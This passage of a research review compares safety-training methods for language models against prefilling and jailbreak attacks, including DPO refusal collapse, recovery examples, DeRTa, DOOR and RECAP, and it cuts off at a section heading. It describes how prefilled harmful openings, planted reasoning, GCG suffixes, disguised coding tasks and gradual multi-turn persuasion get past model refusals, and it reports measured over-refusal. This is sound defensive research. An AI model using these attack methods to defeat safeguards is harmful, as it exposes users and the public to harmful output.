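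The last row removes part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues' full safety results leave out the models before DPO, so they show that self-generated pairs worked better than the alternatives, but not whether training on those pairs improved the starting model. Razin and colleagues show that such pairs can make a model worse, but didn't test Wang and colleagues' other recipes for comparison.

The starting model and the number of samples probably affected how similar the responses were. If a model refuses half the time on every prompt, four samples include both a refusal and a compliant answer for 87.5 percent of prompts. If it refuses 95 percent of the time, two samples include both for only 9.5 percent. Wang and colleagues' models may have been closer to the first case, which would have let the reward model choose between responses that differed in safety. This is conjecture, because the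 paper doesn't report how many pairs contained two refusals, and nobody has published CHES scores for the pairs.

Wang and colleagues' classifier results offer some indirect support. Two interchangeable refusals would be hard to tell apart, and training on hard-to-separate data gave a higher ASR than training on moderately separable data. However, the classifier uses cues shared across a whole dataset, while CHES compares the two responses within a pair, so the measures could give different results.

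The labels differ in a similar way. Razin and colleagues' results on random tie-breaking and same-type pairs make it fairly clear that training on ties caused the drop in refusals in their setting, whichever answer won. No one has tested whether Wang and colleagues' reward model avoided ties, or picked pairs that differed in safety even when both answers refused.

Refusing less is also different from causing more harm. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average ASR after training on self-generated pairs was about 54 percent when measured by a search for stock refusal phrases, but 14 percent when GPT-4o graded the answers for harm. Self-generated pairs might have looked much less effective if judged only by refusals, although a phrase search gives only a rough count of them. Razin and colleagues report no harm grades, but their examples include answers that plainly comply.

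In Razin and colleagues' experiment, refusals did not collapse when the model trained on human-labelled pairs, even though other models wrote both responses. This is a reason not to always prefer a model's own data. It fits the idea that a clear difference in safety between the two responses matters more than who wrote them, but Razin and colleagues used a lower learning rate for those pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. An experiment could settle the question by training copies of one model separately on pairs with two refusals and pairs with one, and grading both refusal and harm before and after.

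### Would refreshed samples correct the problem?

Both experiments sampled the model's responses once. The three-token example suggests what new samples might change. Before the displacement, two random draws give one No and one Never about 29 percent of the time, and one No and one Yes about 2 percent of the time. Afterward, the first pair appears about 4 percent of the time and the second about 43 percent. A fixed dataset would keep training the model to prefer No to Never, whereas a new one would mostly contain pairs that prefer No to Yes. Moving the hidden state once by the No vector minus the Yes vector would raise the probability of No to 0.90 and cut that of Yes to less than 0.01.

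At that point, however, the most common mixed pair is again "No" and "Never". Refreshed sampling could therefore correct the failure and then recreate the conditions for it. The same would apply to refusals, because the better a model refuses, the more of its pairs consist of two refusals. Many iterative DPO setups also replace the reference model, which resets every margin to zero and lets the next round train just as strongly on the new pairs.

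This cycle is not inevitable. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO model stayed almost perfectly safe in its last two rounds, when nearly all its new pairs must have contained two safe answers. But two safe answers can differ from each other far more than two stock refusals do. Xu and colleagues also didn't report refusal rates or the probabilities of the chosen responses.

Reinforcement learning with fresh samples can also show a form of displacement. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO on mathematics problems with small models. They sampled eight answers per question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, made one update from each question and measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed. Many right answers gained very little, and some became less likely. This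 was worst when the wrong answers were nearly right, because penalising them also penalised the steps they shared with the right ones. Removing the penalty usually gave the right answers larger gains, but it lowered overall performance by 1.3 percent in one test.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) tracked the effect over a longer training run, in models that learned to use tools. The probability of correct responses declined steadily between about steps 60 and 120 even as the reward rose, and the decline later accelerated and destabilised training. The model's internal representations of correct and incorrect responses also became more similar as training went on. Fresh samples evidently didn't correct the problem, although tool use is very different from refusing harmful requests.

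How GRPO treats a group of refusals depends on the reward. If the reward measures only safety, eight refusals all get the same score and produce no update, so the pairs that made the model refuse less in Razin and colleagues' experiment would have no effect. If a reward model also grades style, the refusals will get slightly different scores. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a gap of 0.01 between two refusals can have as much effect as a gap of 1.

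Iterative and online DPO don't provide this protection automatically, but developers can add it by keeping only pairs whose answers differ clearly in safety, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did. As the model improves, it writes fewer compliant answers, so fewer pairs are left to train on.

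## Can fixed examples teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer?

A model that nearly always refuses rarely starts a harmful answer, so its own samples give it little practice at stopping partway through one. Developers can instead provide fixed examples that start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model on 256 such examples. When they tested it by prefilling the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent.

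### How recovery examples work

Each recovery example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $s$. The model reads the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more likely as the next thing it writes. Qi and colleagues minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,s),\,k}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

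The first term covers only the tokens of the refusal, so the model never learns to write the harmful opening. In half of these examples $k$ is zero, which makes them ordinary refusals, and in the other half $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's everyday behaviour, the second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with answers $y'$ that Llama 2 wrote before the training. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

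Recovery examples avoid the weak late updates that Lyu and colleagues described, because the model assigns low probability to a refusal in the middle of a phishing email. Suppose a model turns back after 5 percent of harmful openings and a single logit controls the choice. Training on a recovery example raises the log-probability of turning back, whose slope with respect to that logit is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. An on-policy method that starts from the same opening gets a reward only when the model turns back, so the slope of its expected reward is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The fixed example's gradient is therefore about twenty times larger. Once the model turns back half the time, it is only twice as large, and methods that rescale rewards, such as GRPO, narrow the gap further.

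With five-token prefixes, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent. The training also helped against attacks that supply no prefix. Against GCG, an automated search for harmful prompt suffixes, the ASR fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent on the same benchmark, and in a test that varies the sampling settings it fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The model's predictions late in a harmful answer also moved much further from the base model's.

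More refusal training of any kind could explain part of this improvement, but probably not most of it. Lyu and colleagues trained the same chat model further on ordinary refusals, and prefilling still usually succeeded, though they used a cruder judge.

### Practising the turn at every position

A recovery example contains one turn from harm to refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) introduces Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), which adds a turn at every token of the harmful answer. Its loss for one example is

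$$-\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x,h_{<k})\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log\pi_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid x,h_{<t}).$$

The first part is the same recovery loss. The second trains the model to give the word "sorry" a high probability at each position $t$, so a 200-token harmful answer trains the model to stop at 200 positions instead of one. The researchers used 3,000 harmful requests, refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and harmful answers from an altered copy of a Llama 3 model.

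They trained Llama 3 70B with each part alone and with both. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Test | Ordinary refusals | With harmful prefixes | With "sorry" at every position | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing harmful text outside the chat format | 95.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmful request hidden in a coding task | 86.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Average of six attacks | 70.6 | 47.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |

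The test in the first row isn't strictly a prefilling test, but it also depends on whether the model will stop after harmful text has begun. Training with harmful prefixes alone removed about three-quarters of the successful attacks on that test and none in the coding task. The harmful part of the coding task appears only after the model has written a lot of code, and one switch from harmful text to a refusal per example was apparently too little practice for that. DPO on the same safe and harmful answers also failed to improve results on the coding task and did worse than DeRTa on every test.

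A model that stops late might already have given away something useful. The researchers rescored the results under a stricter rule that counts any harmful step or piece of information as a successful attack. The attack success rate barely changed, so the model nearly always stopped before it reached the harmful steps.

Other methods change what the model does when it stops partway through a harmful answer. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to write a special reset token after an unsafe passage and then start its answer over. The unsafe passage stays in the model's context during the second attempt, and the software removes it before showing the result. The researchers found that the second answers were "almost always safe". According to *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), developers typically train such resets with SFT, leaving the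 harmful passage out of the loss, and often add DPO. That paper proposes a shorter correction, in which the model names the type of violation and goes back only as far as necessary. Both methods rely on software to discard the unsafe passage, and anyone who runs an open model controls that software.

Preference data can also contain corrections. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes Course-Correction, a 2024 method that applies reinforcement-learning techniques to a synthetic set of corrections to train a model to correct itself before it produces harmful content. *SAFER* (2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning. In some of its preference pairs, the chosen response begins with part of a mistaken judgement about whether the request is safe and then corrects it.

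### Why DPO stops improving the refusal

Zhao and colleagues asked why models trained with DPO resist prefilling less well than models given recovery training, even though DPO also learns from both refusals and harmful answers. They treat each response as a single choice with its own logit. The DPO weight then scales both the rise in the refusal's logit and the fall in the harmful answer's. This weight shrinks to roughly $e^{-\beta C}$ once the gap between the two log-ratios exceeds $C$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, the value they used, and training has made the harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely without changing the refusal's probability. The gap is then 10 and the weight is 0.007, so DPO barely changes either logit, even if the refusal is still only 30 percent likely.

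SFT on the refusal would continue in this situation, because its updates fade only as the refusal becomes nearly certain.

The second problem, which Song and colleagues raised in their theory of coverage, is that DPO can make responses outside the training pairs more likely. DPO's update has no term that lowers the logits of those responses, whereas SFT on the refusal slightly lowers the logit of every other response, in proportion to its probability.

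Measurements on the trained models agree with this analysis. After a harmful prefix, the DPO model gave the tokens of the reference refusals even less probability than the original model did. Some of the lost probability presumably went to other safe continuations, because DPO still lowered the ASR under prefilling.

### The two-part loss and the token weights

Zhao and colleagues' own method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), trains the refusal and the harmful answer with separate terms:

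$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x,h_{<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The first term is recovery training. The second, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model. Its updates shrink as the harmful answer becomes rare, because pushing harmful answers down without a limit badly damaged the models' general abilities. Since the two terms are separate, making the harmful answer unlikely no longer stops the model from learning the refusal. A further term, as in Qi and colleagues' loss, preserves ordinary answers to harmless requests.

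All the data was fixed before training. The original model wrote the refusals, an altered copy of it wrote the harmful answers, and the researchers checked each pair by hand. The refusals are therefore self-generated in the sense used here, but the model wrote them in reply to the request alone, and the researchers later inserted them after the opening of a harmful answer. The model would rarely have written those refusals at that point.

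A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the refusal tokens that matter most. It multiplies the loss on token $t$ by

$$\left(\frac{\pi^*(s_t\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t\mid\cdot)}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

where the dot stands for everything written so far and $\pi^*$ is ideally a perfectly safe policy. In practice, Zhao and colleagues use a model trained with DPO. With $\tau=5$, as in their main results, the weights are mild. If the DPO model gives "cannot" a probability of 60 percent and the reference model gives it 2 percent, the ratio is 30 and the weight is about 2. A token that both models find equally likely has a weight of 1. On examples with a harmful prefix, words that mark the turn, such as "cannot", received high weights. The results did not depend much on the exact formula.

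### What DOOR achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B with several methods and tested them on held-out harmful requests, with prefixes of 3 to 25 tokens. All figures below are percentages.

| Training | Llama, prefilled ASR | Llama, multi-turn ASR | Llama, over-refusal | Gemma, prefilled ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7 | 52.1 | 40.9 | 34.6 |
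| DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 | 45.6 | 6.0 |
| SFT with harmful prefixes | 7.1 | 51.1 | 39.6 | 1.0 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 | 0.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 0.5 |

On Llama, W-DOOR lowered the prefilled ASR by 51.3 points, and 47.6 of those points came from SFT with harmful prefixes (third row). The unlearning term and the token weights contributed the other 3.7. They helped more against GCG, where the ASR was 14.3 percent after SFT with prefixes and 9.3 percent after DOOR.

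Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of harmful prefixes by training models with each loss twice, once with the prefixes in the data and once without. For every method they compared, the model trained with prefixes resisted prefilling significantly better. Models trained without them tended to become more vulnerable as the test prefix grew longer. DPO gained less from the prefixes than SFT did, as expected from the gradient analysis if DPO learns the preferred response poorly. They published this comparison only as curves, and they don't specify whether the DPO model in their main results had prefixes in its training data. The gap between 21.0 and 7.1 percent could therefore reflect the loss, the prefixes or both.

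The multi-turn test, in which a series of requests leads step by step from a harmless subject to a harmful one, produced much weaker results. Resistance to prefilling evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to gradual persuasion. W-DOOR reduced harmful final answers from 49 (52.1 percent) to 42 (44.7 percent) of the 94 conversations in the Llama set. With so few conversations, the standard error is about 5 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked long conversations. The earlier replies in every test conversation also came from the original model, so a trained model had no opportunity to refuse sooner. But representation rerouting, a method that changes the model's internal activity on harmful content, reached 21.3 percent on the same conversations, although 33.8 percent of prefilled attacks succeeded against it.

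W-DOOR also refused slightly more harmless requests than the original Llama model, 44.0 percent compared with 40.9 percent. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some randomly chosen prefixes were too short to contain anything harmful, which would teach the model to break off harmless text. They measured over-refusal only on bare requests, so they didn't test this explanation directly.

### The cost in over-refusal

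Other researchers found a much larger side effect, with DeRTa raising the over-refusal rate on XSTest from 18.8 to 64.0 percent. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought the rate down to 18.0 percent, while the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 8.8 to 13.2 percent. However, the 18.0 percent figure comes from the remaining XSTest prompts, which are very similar to the ones used in training.

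*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) repeated recovery training on Llama 2's chat model with Qi and colleagues' safety data. It compared two sources of harmless examples for the second half of the loss. The first was about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The second was 248 examples made by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep the rest. For instance, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to legally retrieve documents from one.

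| | Before | Recovery training with Alpaca | Recovery training with matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled ASR on HEx-PHI (%) | 62.4 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Prefilled ASR on SORRY-Bench (%) | 47.6 | 18.2 | 25.1 |
| Refusals on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts (%) | 4.9 | 99.9 | 55.3 |
| Refusals on school mathematics problems (%) | 0.2 | 51.2 | 1.0 |

With Alpaca, the model resisted prefilling almost as well as Qi and colleagues' model had, but it refused practically every borderline request and half of the mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues' model lost little on AlpacaEval, but that test contains few requests that merely sound dangerous, so its scores would not show this kind of over-refusal. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the rates are approximate, but errors in the search are unlikely to explain a rise from 5 to nearly 100 percent.

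They attribute the problem to refusal triggers, harmless wording that the model learns to associate with refusing because it appeared in harmful training requests. When they rephrased the harmless versions of those requests to resemble the originals less and less, the refusal rate after recovery training fell from 66.9 to 31.7 percent. The matched examples teach the model to answer requests that contain such wording, which explains why 248 of them reduced over-refusal more than 22,000 general ones did.

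Sampling from the current model may not prevent this over-refusal. Xue and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 model with on-policy reinforcement learning from the bare prompt. With Alpaca as the harmless data, its refusal rate on the same borderline prompts rose from 16.8 to 98.5 percent. They didn't test that model with prefilled answers, so we can't tell from this experiment which approach resists prefilling better.

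### Resistance without any harmful prefixes

Fixed data other than recovery examples also helps. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) train models to adopt the character of an honest, kind and upright person, a method they call Supervised Safe-Role Fine-Tuning (SSRFT). Another model, Qwen3-Max, answered personality and values questionnaires in that character and then rewrote the questions as everyday situations. These answers make up most of the data, and the rest is 240 refusals in the same voice. For comparison, Pang and colleagues used the same amount of ordinary SFT data, consisting of general conversations and refusals of the same 240 requests.

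The table shows the average ASR in percent on three sets of harmful requests when the answer starts with a stock phrase of agreement.

| Model | Before | Ordinary SFT | SSRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 75.9 | 65.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 70.4 | 42.6 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6 | 41.3 | 19.6 |
| LRC-4B | 24.7 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.0 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

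Without prefilling, ordinary SFT reduced Gemma's ASR to 6.5 percent and Llama's to 3.1 percent, so both models show the familiar shallow pattern. SSRFT cut the prefilled ASR by more than half on all four base models, although its data contained no harmful openings. Refusals that explain their reasons, and a character that stays consistent through a whole answer, may affect later tokens in a way that stock refusals don't. The gains were less reliable on models that already had safety training, and SSRFT increased the prefilled ASR on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

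These rates aren't comparable to Qi and colleagues' 2.8 to 4.5 percent, because Pang and colleagues used a single agreeable opening with no harmful content and did not train any model on recovery examples. Their figures also depend heavily on how readily a model refuses in general. A version of SSRFT without the everyday situations brought Gemma's prefilled ASR down to 4.4 percent, but that model fully answered only 9.6 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 42.0 percent for the full version.

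Pang and colleagues also ran an RLHF experiment on LRC-4B with 1 percent of the usual data. The prefilled ASR rose from 24.7 to 52.4 percent, while the ordinary ASR stayed at about 37 percent. Because the training had no effect on ordinary refusals, the experiment is a poor test of on-policy learning.

### How much the prefixes account for

DeRTa's comparison best isolates the effect of training on harmful prefixes, because nothing else changed. This training stopped about 74 percent of the attacks that otherwise succeeded in the text-continuation test. Before-and-after comparisons on prefilling attacks show larger reductions: 92 percent for Qi and colleagues at forty tokens, 87 percent for Zhao and colleagues' SFT on Llama, and 95 percent for Xue and colleagues on HEx-PHI. Those figures include the effect of extra refusal training, but training on ordinary refusals did little against prefilling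 in Lyu and colleagues' experiment and left high attack success rates in Pang and colleagues'. Together, these results suggest that training on harmful prefixes in fixed data can stop between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the prefilling attacks that would otherwise succeed, without sampling from the current model.

This estimate applies to test prefixes that resemble the training ones. Qi and colleagues trained with up to 100 harmful tokens and tested with at most 40, and nobody in these experiments searched for the most effective prefix against the trained model. An ASR of 2.8 percent on their 330 requests is about nine harmful answers, which is the most that even a perfect on-policy method could remove. Any larger advantage would have to appear on unfamiliar prefixes, in long conversations or in a lower rate of over-refusal.

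## What does reinforcement learning from compromised reasoning add?

Developers can start a model from a harmful opening, let it write its own continuation and reward it if the result is safe, instead of giving it fixed recovery examples. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, do this with RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling). When they planted unsafe reasoning in a model with eight billion parameters, it gave a safe answer 98.7 percent of the time after RECAP, compared with 79.2 percent after ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning. The difference shows that training on compromised openings helps, but Peng and colleagues trained no model on fixed continuations of the same openings, so it doesn't show whether the model had to write its own.

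### How reasoning models follow a bad start

RECAP is designed for reasoning models, which write a chain of reasoning before their final answer. Anyone who can prefill such a model's output can insert text into the reasoning and then let the model write the answer.

Peng and colleagues had a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model reason about each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, then had other models continue from the first 200 words of that reasoning. GPT-4o judged the final answers, and the safety score is the percentage it judged safe. The score of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 72.2 to 35.1 percent, and the score of Qwen3-4B, a safer model with different training, fell from 95.2 to 76.7 percent. Good reasoning also helped the weak model, whose score rose from 14.0 to 51.1 percent when it continued from the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning.

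### How RECAP trains a model

Peng and colleagues trained DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B, two models that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. For their training set, Peng and colleagues used 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems.

Before training, other models write the compromised prefixes. For a harmful prompt, a weakly aligned model produces several chains of reasoning, and a safety classifier helps pick an unsafe one. For a harmless prompt, a model that refuses too much writes reasoning that leads towards a refusal. Half of the harmful and harmless prompts come with the first 500 words of such reasoning as a prefix. The other half, and all the mathematics problems, have no prefix.

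During training, the current policy writes 16 continuations of each prompt, each with the rest of the reasoning and a final answer. A reward model scores only the final answer. The update uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With rewards $R_1,\dots,R_{16}$, the advantage of continuation $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}.$$

If four of the 16 continuations end safely with a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each safe continuation then has an advantage of +1.73, and each unsafe one has −0.58. The objective adds these up over tokens,

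$$\mathcal J=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i(|o_i|-\ell)}\sum_{i}\sum_{t=\ell+1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t})\,\hat A_i\big)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the whole output and $\ell$ is the length of the prefix, or zero for a bare prompt. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ divides the token's probability under the current model by its probability under the slightly older copy that wrote it, and clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing that ratio.

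The sum starts at $\ell+1$, so the prefix affects what the model writes next, but the update never rewards or penalises the prefix. Without this mask, a continuation that turned away from the unsafe reasoning would also earn that reasoning a positive advantage, and the model would learn to write it. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which restarts coding agents from saved partial attempts, masks the earlier tokens for the same reason. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also conditions on text from another policy while keeping the updates on-policy, but does so to help models learn hard problems. In all three methods, the model writes an on-policy continuation of an off-policy prefix.

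DAPO also discards a prompt if its 16 answers are all bad or all good, so on-policy training needs some successes to start from. Before training, these models already gave safe answers after 45 and 49 percent of the compromised prefixes in the StrongREJECT test. Peng and colleagues did not try RECAP on a model that almost never recovers from a compromised prefix.

### The main results

For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained the same models on the same dataset with SFT and with ordinary DAPO, which has no prefixes. The second numerical column below gives results for the prefilling test, which uses unsafe reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. WildJailbreak and Fortress disguise harmful requests with role-play and similar tricks, and nothing is prefilled. The last two columns show helpfulness on harmless prompts, so a higher score means less over-refusal. All figures are percentages,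 averaged over three runs.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest, helpful | Fortress harmless, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSLlama-8B, original | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
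| DSQwen-14B, original | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 57.9 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| SFT | 85.4 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| DAPO | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 67.9 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 80.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |

The DAPO results partly confirm the theoretical prediction that sampling from bare prompts helps ordinary refusals most. On DSQwen-14B, DAPO matched RECAP on ordinary harmful requests, but the DAPO-trained model still answered unsafely after about one in five compromised prefixes. However, DAPO also cut each original model's unsafe answers in the prefilling test by about 62 percent without training on any compromised prefixes. What the models learned from bare prompts evidently also helped them respond safely after compromised prefixes.

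RECAP gave 94 percent fewer unsafe answers than DAPO on DSLlama-8B and 90 percent fewer on DSQwen-14B. It also did better on the two jailbreak benchmarks, so the benefit wasn't limited to planted reasoning. Ordinary DAPO was less consistent on those benchmarks, and it scored below SFT on Fortress for both models.

RECAP did not increase over-refusal, whereas recovery training on fixed data had raised it sharply in some experiments. On DSLlama-8B, RECAP kept helpfulness on XSTest at the original model's level, while SFT and DAPO lowered it by 10 to 12 points. RECAP also matched or slightly exceeded DAPO's scores on two sets of mathematics problems.

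Because GPT-4o had judged whether the answers were safe, Peng and colleagues also had three people rate 250 of them. These raters judged 82.0 percent safe after DAPO training and 92.8 percent safe after RECAP, close to GPT-4o's 82.4 and 93.6 percent.

### How many prefixes, how long and from where

Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts that start from compromised reasoning. They used DSLlama-8B, included no mathematics problems and added no prefixes to harmless prompts.

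| Share with a compromised prefix | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest, helpful | Fortress harmless, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DAPO) | 87.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| 25 percent | 95.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| 50 percent | 96.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| 75 percent | 96.8 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 percent | 97.4 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 | 88.8 |

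Peng and colleagues chose to add a prefix to 50 percent of harmful prompts as the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness. On safety alone, 75 percent was better. The prefilling score was highest at 100 percent, but resistance to jailbreaks dropped, which they attribute to this training never requiring the model to start safe reasoning by itself. However, the same model answered 98.7 percent of ordinary StrongREJECT requests safely, so it could start safe reasoning when the request was plainly harmful.

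Longer prefixes helped up to a point. The prefilling score rose from 93.0 percent with 100-word prefixes to 98.4 percent with 500 words, then fell to 97.1 percent with 700, a difference of four requests out of 313. The loss of helpfulness at 700 words was clearer, about 4.5 points on both tests of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model comes to rely too much on the planted reasoning when there is so much of it.

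The content of the prefixes had the largest effect. In a separate comparison on harmful prompts from another dataset, STAR-1, the prefilling score was 96.8 percent with unsafe prefixes, 82.4 percent with none and 57.8 percent with safe ones. Safe prefixes also reduced the score on ordinary requests to 71.9 percent, from 97.4 percent without prefixes. A model that starts from safe reasoning can earn the reward by following it, so it gets no practice at correcting a mistake. DAPO's filter probably made this worse by discarding prompts on which every continuation was safe.

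Ordinary DAPO scored 79.2, 82.4 and 87.5 percent on the prefilling test in these three experiments with DSLlama-8B, depending on the training prompts, so differences of a few points between experiments are weak evidence. RECAP's advantage over ordinary training is better supported. It was 19.5 points when GRPO replaced DAPO in both arms, and 11.8 points when the reward was a simple safe-or-unsafe verdict. On Qwen3-4B, prefixes from a Llama model worked as well as prefixes from a Qwen model, raising the score from 80.2 to 99.7 percent.

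### Stress tests

In the prefilling test, the model can correct itself before it answers. Peng and colleagues also tested models by replacing the entire chain of reasoning with unsafe text, so that the model had to go straight to the answer. RECAP models answered safely 98.1 and 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.3 and 73.5 percent for DAPO. In another test, an attacker planted the reasoning again after the model had corrected it, up to three times in all. DSLlama-8B's score fell to 97.4 percent with RECAP and to 69.7 percent with DAPO.

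Attacks on the prompt itself were more successful. After RECAP, DSLlama-8B scored between 78.9 and 84.8 percent against three versions of an attack that disguises requests as coding tasks, and 88.1 percent against GCG. The DAPO model scored 17 to 27 points lower on these attacks. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) repeated RECAP training on two models and tested them against H-CoT, a published attack on a model's safety reasoning. The models gave safe answers only 50 and 56 percent of the time, up from 16 percent for both before training.

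The timing of the RECAP model's corrections suggests that it does more in the prefilling tests than notice where another model's text ends and its own begins, which would be a much narrower skill than recognising harm. In 69 percent of cases, it first questioned its reasoning more than a quarter of the way through the part it wrote itself. On WildJailbreak, which had no planted text, it questioned its reasoning in 74.2 percent of its answers, compared with 43.9 percent after DAPO.

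Peng and colleagues never test a model by starting its final answer for it, which is how the prefilling tests on ordinary chat models work. Their safety scores can't be compared directly with the attack success rates from the prefilling tests.

### What the comparison isolates

The grid below places the prefilling scores for DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B according to who wrote the responses and where training started.

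| | Bare prompts only | Some compromised prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed responses** | SFT: 57.5 / 59.1 | No result |
| **The model's own samples** | DAPO: 79.2 / 80.5 | RECAP: 98.7 / 98.1 |

RECAP and DAPO share an algorithm, a reward and a set of prompts, so the difference of 18 to 20 points between them is good evidence that coverage matters. The difference of about 22 points between SFT and DAPO is harder to interpret because DAPO samples from the current model and also makes poor responses less likely, while SFT does neither. Either change could have produced the gain.

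The comparison most relevant to on-policy data is missing. It would require training a model with SFT or DPO on fixed continuations of RECAP's own prefixes. If that model also scored about 98 percent, fresh samples would have added nothing to resistance against compromised reasoning. This is quite possible, since fixed recovery examples stopped roughly 75 to 90 percent of prefilling attacks in ordinary chat models, and RECAP's 90 to 94 percent improvement over DAPO is only slightly above that range.

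Two existing methods come close to providing the missing comparison. Peng and colleagues used SFT and DPO to train DSLlama-8B with Backtracking, the reset-token method. The model scored 67.5 percent on the prefilling test, below even DAPO. But Backtracking teaches a different behaviour, and they don't describe training it on RECAP's prefixes. *AdvChain* (2025) is closer in content, with 1,000 fixed SFT examples of reasoning that goes wrong and is then corrected. Of these, 800 use harmful prompts and 200 use harmless ones where the mistake is too much caution. They cover the same two kinds of error as RECAP but with different text, so comparing the two methods' results wouldn't be a controlled comparison either.

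Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison between columns by training RECAP with and without compromised prefixes, keeping everything else the same, and found a smaller effect. On a 14-billion-parameter model that shares DSQwen-14B's origin, prefixes raised the prefilled safety score from 92.7 to 99.0 percent. On an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the score was 99.8 percent without them and 99.4 percent with them. That model started at 87.9 percent before training, so ordinary reinforcement learning may have already fixed everything the prefixes could have. Zhou and colleagues also used shorter test prefixes than Peng and colleagues did. Covering compromised reasoning in training clearly helps a model that tends to follow it, but a model that already resists it may learn the rest from bare prompts.

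### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same prompts

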